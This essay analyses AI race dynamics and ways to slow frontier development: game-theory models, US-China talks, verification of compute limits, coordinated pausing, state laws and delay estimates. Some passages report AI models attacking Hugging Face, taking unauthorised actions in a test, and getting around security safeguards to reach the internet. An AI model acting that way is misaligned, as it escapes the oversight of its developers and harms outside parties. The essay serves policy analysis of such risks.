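Two teams are racing at full enmity, with a maximum capability of 2. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the added risk of disaster from cutting safety slightly exactly offsets the better odds of winning, so both stay fully safe. If each knows only its own capability, weak teams reduce safety to compensate, and each team's safety level is half its capability. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety level averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is one in three.

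If both capabilities are public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%. The same formulas give these risks for other cases:

| What teams know | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% | 60% |
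| Only their own | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% | 67% |

More information can sometimes lower the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own, when enmity is low and cutting corners on safety helps a great deal.

This doesn't necessarily count against agreements, even though they need rivals to learn about one another. The teams in this model can't make agreements, and knowing how close the race is endangers them. An inspector could report whether a company had crossed a limit without revealing how far below it the company was. Anthropic revealed more than that in November when it published its loss curve, which gives rivals some idea of its progress.

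### When a pause serves both states

Roussel and colleagues ask how costly a loss of control would have to be before two states paused out of self-interest. They assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, an estimate they base on surveys of researchers, and that one that wins while pausing has none. The result depends on four things:

- the gap in capability between the states
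- how much better it is to win than to lose
- the cost of losing control, relative to the benefit of winning safely
- uncertainty about the technology, which makes the more capable state less sure of winning.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states with little uncertainty, the paper's formulas imply that both will race if the harm from losing control is less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning. If the harm is between 1.6 and 8.9 times the benefit, each will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9 times, each will pause even if its rival races, because a state that pauses still has an 18% chance of winning, and its win would be safe. If only one state pauses, the risk of catastrophe falls from 15% to about 12%.

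The stakes matter too. If the loser keeps 30% of what the winner gets, the 1.6 falls to 0.8.

A large lead makes a joint pause harder. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, and the harm from losing control is twice the benefit of winning. The leader pauses, but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard would join a pause only if the harm were at least 3.6 times the benefit. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because export controls that lengthen the American lead could give China more reason to refuse a joint slowdown.

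An essay in Lawfare also argues that a truce makes most sense when a race is close, because both powers could then get transformative AI at about the same time, preserving the balance between them. Armstrong and colleagues found that the leader is also most tempted to neglect safety in a close race, so closely matched rivals have the most to fear if they can't agree.

Although the paper refers to a moratorium, one state still wins safely after both have paused, so the result supports slow, careful development more directly than it supports a lasting ban, under which nobody would win.

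Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions behind a race also count against it. A race for national security makes sense only if the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over states with nuclear weapons. But then rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system that could defeat a superpower's army could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overthrow their own government. If each of these three dangers had a 25% chance of ruining the state that raced, the combined chance of ruin would be 58%, above the 50% threshold in the example.

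*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) builds on this work and warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The argument is weakest on the concentration of power, because the leaders who decide whether to race might gain that power themselves. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will build. Restraint becomes the better choice if an agreement can reduce the chance that China builds it to below 10%.

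The result also depends on the danger in other models. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a single round between the United States and China, which ends with each sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes make the rivalry worse, but adding an existential risk that builds up can create conditions for cooperation. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the worked example, that is true only above the 50% threshold, and only if each trusts the other.

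### Whether rivals agree about the danger

The example assumes that both states have the same estimate of p. If one puts it at 60% and the other at 30%, the less worried state will race whatever happens. If the more worried state knows this, it will race too. An agreement therefore depends on persuading the less worried state.

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments disagreed in public about safeguards, and both rejected a slowdown. Leicht and Singer (2026) note in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that China's foreign ministry called Amodei's proposal "fearmongering". Trump called AI risks a hoax in the same week. Ten days later, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi Jinping urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Singer thinks China's first reaction came largely from fear of American containment,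 and could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

The U.S. and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Talks like these could help each side learn how worried the other is.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more concerned, citing the AI safety institutes founded since 2023 and President Biden's order that developers share safety test results. But Trump revoked that order in 2025, so official concern can also fall.

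The leading American companies, whose chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, are closer to agreement. Their endorsements fit a trust dilemma, where each is waiting for assurance that the others will slow down too, but they also fit a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants only its rivals to slow down. Anthropic's decision to admit embedded evaluators without waiting for the others is slight evidence of a trust dilemma, because a company that planned to exploit its rivals' restraint would have reason to avoid being watched.

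### More than two players

Restraint is harder with more players, because one defector can spoil it. Suppose a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to keep an agreement. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 59%. That is below the 62% a state needed in the example at a 60% risk. Leicht says not all of the frontier industry supports pacing, and that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains.

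Governments can reduce the number of players by binding all the companies in their territory, but they can also stop those companies from coordinating. According to Leicht and Singer, some people argue that Trump could use antitrust law to do this. Governments are also not single players. Roussel and colleagues point out that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that are bad for the country in the long run.

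### One prize or many

Trump has said that whoever wins with AI wins, which assumes the race has only one prize. If the benefits of AI spread gradually, the loser gets more and the winner less. Changing the example to W = 70 and L = 50 leaves the lower threshold at 17% but cuts the upper one from 50% to 29%, so the prisoner's dilemma covers a much narrower range.

Companies also earn money during the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model countries that receive returns each round until one of them builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most human cognitive work. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's expected payoff when AGI arrives by 18, after subtracting the added danger. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable only if it yields at least 2 more a year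 than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to yield at least 18 more a year.

Agreements therefore become harder to keep as AGI approaches, which is a reason to make them early. Current business incentives add to the difficulty, because a better model attracts customers immediately, so companies often earn more by accelerating than by holding back. Abraham and colleagues also suggest that the United States may be more focused on building frontier models, and China on using them widely. If so, China might lose less from a limit on frontier training, as long as it could keep using the models it had.

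### Paying for restraint

States can also change the payoffs by linking restraint to other things they want. In the example, at a 40% risk, racing alone is worth 60 and shared restraint is worth 50. If both states received trade benefits worth 12, but only while both held back, shared restraint would be worth 62 and the prisoner's dilemma would become a trust dilemma.

The September summit covered both trade and AI, which such a bargain would link. The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026) lists an extended tariff truce, a Chinese promise to buy American coal and the new AI dialogue as separate outcomes. Governments could make future trade terms depend on AI limits, but a state that valued those terms for their own sake might hesitate to cancel them over a suspected violation.

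Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* names American chip export controls and China's access to American models as two issues closer to AI that the dialogue has to address. Concessions on either could reward China for holding back, but more chips would also let it catch up faster if the agreement failed. The essay also describes an earlier, easier case of restraint, in which the two countries announced a limit on the role of AI that each already favoured for its own reasons, so they had to negotiate only when and how to announce it.

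## Institutions for cooperation and what they can verify

In a trust dilemma, a state holds back only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. Inspectors can raise that confidence if they can catch cheating. People have proposed four main kinds of institution for AI: an international inspection body, a joint research laboratory, a network of national institutes, and an agreement among companies to pause when a test finds something dangerous. The more an institution is meant to do, the more its members must reveal to one another, and the harder it is to get rivals to join.

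### Inspectors, a shared laboratory and national institutes

The usual model for an AI inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Countries declare their nuclear material and facilities, and the agency's inspectors check that no material has gone missing. An AI agency would similarly set safety standards, keep a register of large groups of chips and visit data centres.

The IAEA's record shows some of the limits of this model. In the 1980s its inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq because they mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought broader powers to look for undeclared sites. It still can't punish violations, only report them to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. It also doesn't inspect the weapons programmes of the five countries that the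 Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which include those two. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers above all, which is nearly the opposite of the IAEA's job.

A joint laboratory would bring the most dangerous research into one place. *Taking control* (2023) proposes a Multinational AGI Consortium, or "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory. Scientists from all the member countries would work there on controlling advanced AI, while global limits on compute restrained everyone else. They would also set up an emergency system through which world leaders could quickly halt development. Members could learn what the most advanced project was doing from their own scientists there. But unlike CERN, which publishes results that give no country a military advantage, an AI laboratory might have to share dangerous discoveries among rivals while keeping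 them from everyone else.

National safety institutes require much less of their governments. Britain and the United States founded the first ones in 2023, and in November 2024 nine countries, not including China, and the European Union launched a network to compare testing methods and run joint tests. The network can't give orders to a company or a government, but the institutes can work out how to measure a limit before anyone has agreed to one. Rivals have to agree on the measurement first, as the companies found when they began comparing pretraining loss.

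### Pausing when a model fails a test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), propose a scheme for the companies themselves. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or designing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models too.
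4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and puts precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers would stop training, restrict access to similar models they had already released, and stop publishing related research, so that nobody else could quickly build the same thing. Since a company can't take back a model that people have downloaded, participants would have to keep their frontier models on their own servers.

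The 2023 pause letter called on everyone to stop immediately, whereas this scheme requires only testing unless a model fails, which makes it much easier to join. But it depends heavily on the definition of failure, which Alaga and Schuett leave open. If the threshold is too low, a false alarm could halt an industry, and if it is too high, a dangerous model will pass. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause on finding "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but each expert could decide what "sufficiently" meant.

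The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 was a fair test of such a scheme. OpenAI had promised that if a model reached the "critical" level of risk in its safety framework, the company would pause development until it had better controls. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that several outside experts thought the attack might have crossed that level, but OpenAI had not confirmed it. The company deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved, which resembles the fourth step, but no joint pause followed. Hugging Face had detected the break-in days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, so a scheme that relies on the developer to warn others could start late.

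Alaga and Schuett describe four ways developers could coordinate a pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or they could sign an agreement to pause. They could hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of them failed the auditor's tests. Or a law could require them to test and pause. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to some of these, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. If an auditor or regulator passed on warnings about failed tests, the companies would not have to deal with one another directly, which might avoid part of the problem.

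### What inspectors could see

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and track it from owner to owner. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that records from the companies that supply data centres could help reveal hidden ones. A government that concealed a data centre would still have to buy electrical and cooling equipment for it.

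The lower an agreement's limit on training compute, the more accurate the count of chips has to be. Suppose factories have made a million H100 chips and inspectors can find all but 1,000. By MIRI's estimate, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the upper limit in its draft treaty. The missing 1,000 could do it in about 12 days, but would need about 32 years to perform 10²⁷ operations. An error of 0.1% in the count could therefore defeat a halt with a low limit, but would matter much less to an agreement that restricted only the largest training runs.

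Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can visit. Cameras can show whether anyone moves chips or tampers with monitoring equipment. IAEA inspectors also carry out design information verification, which means checking that a facility matches the plans its owners declared. In a data centre, the same check might reveal an extra hall of chips or undeclared cables to another building.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could read the code, but that would reveal the owner's secrets. They could instead measure power draw, network traffic and similar signals from outside. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks, while answering users' questions takes more or less computing as demand changes, and software might learn to tell the two apart. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests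 letting inspectors see the code at some data centres for a limited time, so that they can match each pattern of activity to the work that produced it. They could train their software on those examples and then use it at other sites without reading the code there. According to that report, it is unclear whether this would work between states. A government that wanted to cheat could try to make training look like ordinary use.

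Even good detection software would raise many false alarms if few sites broke the rules. If inspectors monitored 2,000 sites, ten of which were cheating, software that caught 95% of the cheats but also flagged 2% of honest sites would flag about 49 sites, of which only nine or ten would be guilty. That would be quite useful if inspectors could visit all 49, but dangerous if the only possible response was to accuse another country of breaking a treaty. Scher and colleagues avoid relying on such guesses by requiring continuous on-site checks, with the chips powered off if the checks fall short.

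Better measurements will still leave another gap. When a company uses its models to write code for their successors, the chips process requests just as they do for customers. Software that can tell training from ordinary use would therefore miss much of the automated research that most worries Amodei and others. To find it, inspectors would have to know who was making the requests and why.

Developers can also spread training over many small groups of chips, which makes inspections of large data centres less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tracking chips from owner to owner and encouraging whistleblowers would still work. An engineer may know what a program is for even when its electricity use doesn't reveal it.

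### Why research is harder to see

A large data centre is hard to hide, but a few researchers looking for better algorithms are easier to hide because they need only an office and enough chips for their experiments. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute could match a leader that had paused in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could in about four and a half years.

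These dates are very uncertain. The estimate could plausibly be anywhere from five to 14 months, so the project with a tenth of the compute might need between 17 months and almost four years. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less compute for experiments, but AI that did research well could speed it up again.

Governments already restrict some research on biological and chemical weapons within their own borders, and Carlsmith thinks they could do the same with AI. Verifying that a rival has done so is much harder. Even if the United States confirmed that China had built no new data centres, it might be unable to rule out a secret state team working on algorithms. Ruling out such teams everywhere would require surveillance that is itself frightening.

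An agreement could compensate for some undetected progress by tightening its limits over time. If algorithms kept improving at the estimated rate, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident for at least a few years, and possibly longer, that nobody was building a system that could end the world, but he doubts this would hold for decades.

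### Why approval is harder than stopping

Carlsmith distinguishes stopping AI progress (red-lighting) from approving a further step (green-lighting). Inspectors can stop progress by tracking compute, but to approve a further step they may have to learn exactly how a developer built its system.

Within one country, approval of AI models can work much as it does for aircraft. A company gives a regulator its argument that a new model is safe, including its trade secrets, and the regulator's staff promise not to share those secrets. The companies keep competing, and the regulator, like the US Federal Aviation Administration, doesn't build the products it approves.

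Carlsmith sees no obvious neutral party to do this job between rival countries. If an international body employed Chinese experts, or people who might secretly work for China, American officials would expect any algorithm they submitted to reach Beijing. China would have the same worry about Americans. If an algorithm leaked, the country that submitted it would lose its lead, and any secret project could use the better algorithm on whatever chips it had hidden. Approving progress could therefore shorten the time during which the institution could restrain anyone.

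*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* offers the reassurance that, if AI is advancing quickly, the secrets inspectors learn may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. But restraint is meant to slow AI down, so the better an agreement worked, the longer stolen secrets would keep their value.

Countries could avoid the problem by sharing their research openly, as the AI Futures Project recommends in its Plan A. The leading country would then give up its advantage in algorithms, even though the agreement might later collapse. Countries could also halt all progress and postpone the question of how to approve new systems. Carlsmith thinks fewer countries would accept a halt, and that they might suddenly need a way to approve systems if it began to fail. He also mentions AI-assisted evaluation, in which an AI inspector might, for example, read a developer's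 code and report only whether the system had passed. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, which raises the alignment problem again.

### Laws and pledges by December 2026

Among the recent measures, only the American state laws on large developers are binding. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) set out their main terms.

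| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to those in the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

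In December 2026 only California's law is in force. New York's applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. A fine that small is unlikely to deter a company from releasing a valuable model, although bad publicity might.

*World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the main international appeals, made over three days at the United Nations in September. None of them obliged a company or government to act. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day the secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing", while Trump rejected any international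 scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face asked the Security Council for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

### The US–China channel

The two governments had been discussing AI on and off for almost three years. According to Fudan University, their presidents agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start a dialogue, and officials held the first round in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

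On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the US and China alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls. Within a week both governments had announced a communication channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, in which the White House said the channel was for "SI incidents" and the Chinese government said it was for "AI incidents".

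If an American company's agents broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a hotline could let Washington tell Beijing that this was an accident before anyone retaliated. But according to Berkowitz, the governments did not make clear which incidents would count or what they would tell each other. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) still described the channel as under development. The channel also gives neither side a way to check what the other reports, and a government can't report an accident that its companies haven't noticed.

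That month the talks moved a little closer to the work of a standards body. Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They could do this without showing each other the models. The exchange would not give either side reason to trust the other's tests, but if both used similar tests, later inspectors could build on them.

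After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for lasting human control. The military promise goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. It would be very hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether an officer considered an AI's recommendation before approving it. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week, so the promise didn't reflect general trust.

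In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai, largely to share the technology more widely. At the following year's conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). These arrangements could win wide support for China's proposals, but a country can offer access to AI without accepting limits on frontier training.

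### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. They should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that it doesn't hack other systems.
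2. An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, according to Basu.

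Two of the signatories have since given outside evaluators internal access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access close to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

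These evaluators can find out what a power meter can't, such as whether staff ignored a warning. Limits on what they publish can still matter a lot, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's October report showed.

Because METR works inside both companies, it is also well placed to act as the shared auditor in Alaga and Schuett's third version. It could learn of a dangerous capability at one company and recognise the same signs at the other. However, there is no agreement that METR may pass on a warning and that both companies will then pause. The terms the companies announced concern access and publication.

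### Who can stop a release

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to examiners who work inside banks, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change what it is doing. METR can publish a damning report, but Anthropic could still release the model. The accord has the same weakness, because it relies only on members of a company's own board to make the company act.

*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* gives the best reply. It accepts that companies' voluntary rules about which protections they need before building more dangerous models aren't enough, but argues that these rules make regulation easier by showing legislators what is practical and making serious precautions seem normal. There is some evidence for this, since several companies had published safety frameworks before California required them. But politicians can treat a pledge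 as a reason not to legislate, as Sacks seemed to do with the accord. Companies can also drop promises that become inconvenient, and Anthropic has dropped its commitment to unilaterally slow or stop.

The US government has also shown that it can delay a model's release. Nolan reports that in mid-2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. The administration did this with few rules and little transparency, so companies can't predict when officials will use this power, and the public can't tell whether they are using it for safety.

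The framework that Amodei and his company proposed in June would make this a clearer legal power. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Independent evaluators would review the developers' tests, and the government could block or deter a dangerous release. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations. This is much stronger than New York's law, but the power to block applies to deployment. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype in an internal test, so a regulator who could act only at release would have been too late to stop it.

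### Whom a coalition leaves out

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) objects that the alliance of democracies Amodei proposed in June would lack verification and legitimacy. Its inspectors could not visit the Chinese data centres its members worried about. Countries outside it would have had no part in writing the rules, though a virus designed with AI would spread to them too. Ryan points out that the nuclear treaties were designed for rivals as well as friends.

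Ryan also discusses a less encouraging precedent. In 2001, after a decade of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. Ryan takes this as a reason to start designing AI verification early. It may also show that states resist inspections that reveal commercial secrets without reliably finding weapons. Biological weapons are hard to find because much of the same equipment can make vaccines or pathogens. Inspectors can count AI chips much as they count nuclear material, but research on algorithms is more like biology in being hard to inspect.

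Even without its rivals' consent, a coalition can record where advanced chips go and refuse to sell more to a country that breaks the rules, because its members control most of the supply. Carlsmith notes that the distinction between voluntary and imposed restraint can become unclear when countries combine rewards with threats of penalties. But a country that joined only because of a threat would have a reason to make its own chips and leave.

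Smaller talks can also move faster. Trump rejected a worldwide scheme at the United Nations and agreed to a hotline with Xi in the same week. The United States and China have the leading developers, so they could agree on the most urgent limits first and invite other countries to join later. Ryan would instead begin with a UN process on verification and give the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks a central role in setting standards. Those countries already have one source of leverage, which is access to their markets. Aguirre wants every government to bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. A large market such as the European Union could put considerable pressure on companies this way, but a small country probably could not.

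### Shared institutions and concentrated power

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate too much power. A national regulator can approve models without controlling any itself. Internationally, the lack of a neutral party pushes countries towards pooling everything in one project or letting the strongest country enforce the rules. A joint laboratory would concentrate power the most. If compute limits stopped everyone else from building advanced AI, the people who ran the laboratory would control the only advanced systems in the world.

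Supporters of shared institutions can reply, as MIRI does, that a race also concentrates power. Carlsmith adds that even a government unworried about misalignment might join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, requiring them to work openly, and setting an expiry date for their powers.

These protections would be easiest to build into an inspection agency that could only count chips and stop training runs, because it would never hold a powerful system of its own. But such an agency also couldn't approve safer systems, so people would wait longer for the benefits of those systems. An expiry date would make it harder for officials to keep emergency powers forever, but every member would also know when to be ready to start racing again.

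## How much time a slowdown could buy

An agreement to slow AI development is only as useful as the time it gains. Amodei wants an extra year or two to study models that already show dangerous behaviour. The measures companies have adopted so far probably gain days or weeks, and even a strict American law might gain no more than about a year.

### Four ways to slow down

A waiting period stops a company from immediately using a new model to build its successors. In November 2026, Anthropic promised an experimental 14-day wait. During the wait, the company can still sell the new model, but its researchers must use older models for work on capabilities. The law Amodei proposes would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

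Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

A compute cap limits how much of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. Under a cap, it might spend 19% on capabilities research, 51% on serving customers, and more than before on safety work. The company would log every job on its chips, sort the jobs into capabilities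 work and other work, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check.

A safety-evidence test holds a model back until its developer convinces reviewers that it is safe. Anthropic's original safety policy was a voluntary version. It listed the safeguards required at each capability level, and the company promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, arguing mainly that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do and that the company would fall behind if it slowed down. Lifland quotes Amodei's November proposal to let the government block a dangerous model's training and internal use as well as its release, which goes further than Amodei's June framework.

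### What companies have delayed so far

OpenAI slowed work on an upcoming model called Astra in early August 2026 because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, citing the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued. Altman said the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI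 training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

Anthropic then revealed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

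These pauses show that a company in a close race will give up some time after a frightening incident. Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that a company might give up time before an incident happens, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. But outsiders can't easily tell how much time Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. The METR staff inside Anthropic may be able to find out. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

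### How long the delays might be

The AI Futures Project estimated these delays with a mathematical model of how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland gives the median results for two milestones: AI that matches the best human researchers, which would fully automate AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
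|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities", as Amodei suggests, would probably gain less time.

A single wait before using a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers carry on with the previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 10% faster. Work that takes 60 days with the old model would take about 55 with the new one, so a 60-day wait delays research by only about five days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same wait would delay it by 30 days. Waiting periods therefore have more effect as AI takes over more of the research, and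 the delays add up over successive models.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day period by 37. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not gain the extra year or two he wants. Their results don't independently confirm Lifland's, because both come from the same model.

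The six-week delay in pretraining gains much less time. Lifland estimates two or three days, though he thinks the model's figure is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but kept doing research, so it could still improve its algorithms and its existing models.

The compute cap has the largest estimated effect. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A formula that Tadepalli (2026) uses in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* suggests why the effect is so large:

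rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a company cut research from 64% of its compute to 15% and kept its research labour the same, progress would slow to about 52% of its previous rate, so a year's work would take about 23 months. The slowdown would be greater if AI agents did much of the research, because the cut would limit them too.

Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely still not be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement, such as an international agreement.

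All these estimates depend heavily on how AI's research skills develop. The AI Futures Project assumes rapid improvement in "research taste", which includes choosing good experiments. In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is much slower to learn one part of research taste, judging whether a good test result will lead to something valuable in real use. Such judgements are hard to check, so it is hard to train AI to make them. The variant predicts that nearly all white-collar work will be automated in June 2027 if AI improves at this skill as fast as at the rest of research taste, and in February 2029 if it improves at a sixth of that rate.

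That one assumption changes the date by 20 months, more than any of the measures above does. If ronbodkin is right, researchers may get most of the extra time Amodei wants without a slowdown, but they can't count on it.

### Compute caps or safety evidence

Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that safety-evidence tests won't work yet, even though they seem the natural choice for anyone who wants developers to advance only as far as they safely can. Such tests slow dangerous models but not safe ones, whereas a compute cap slows both.

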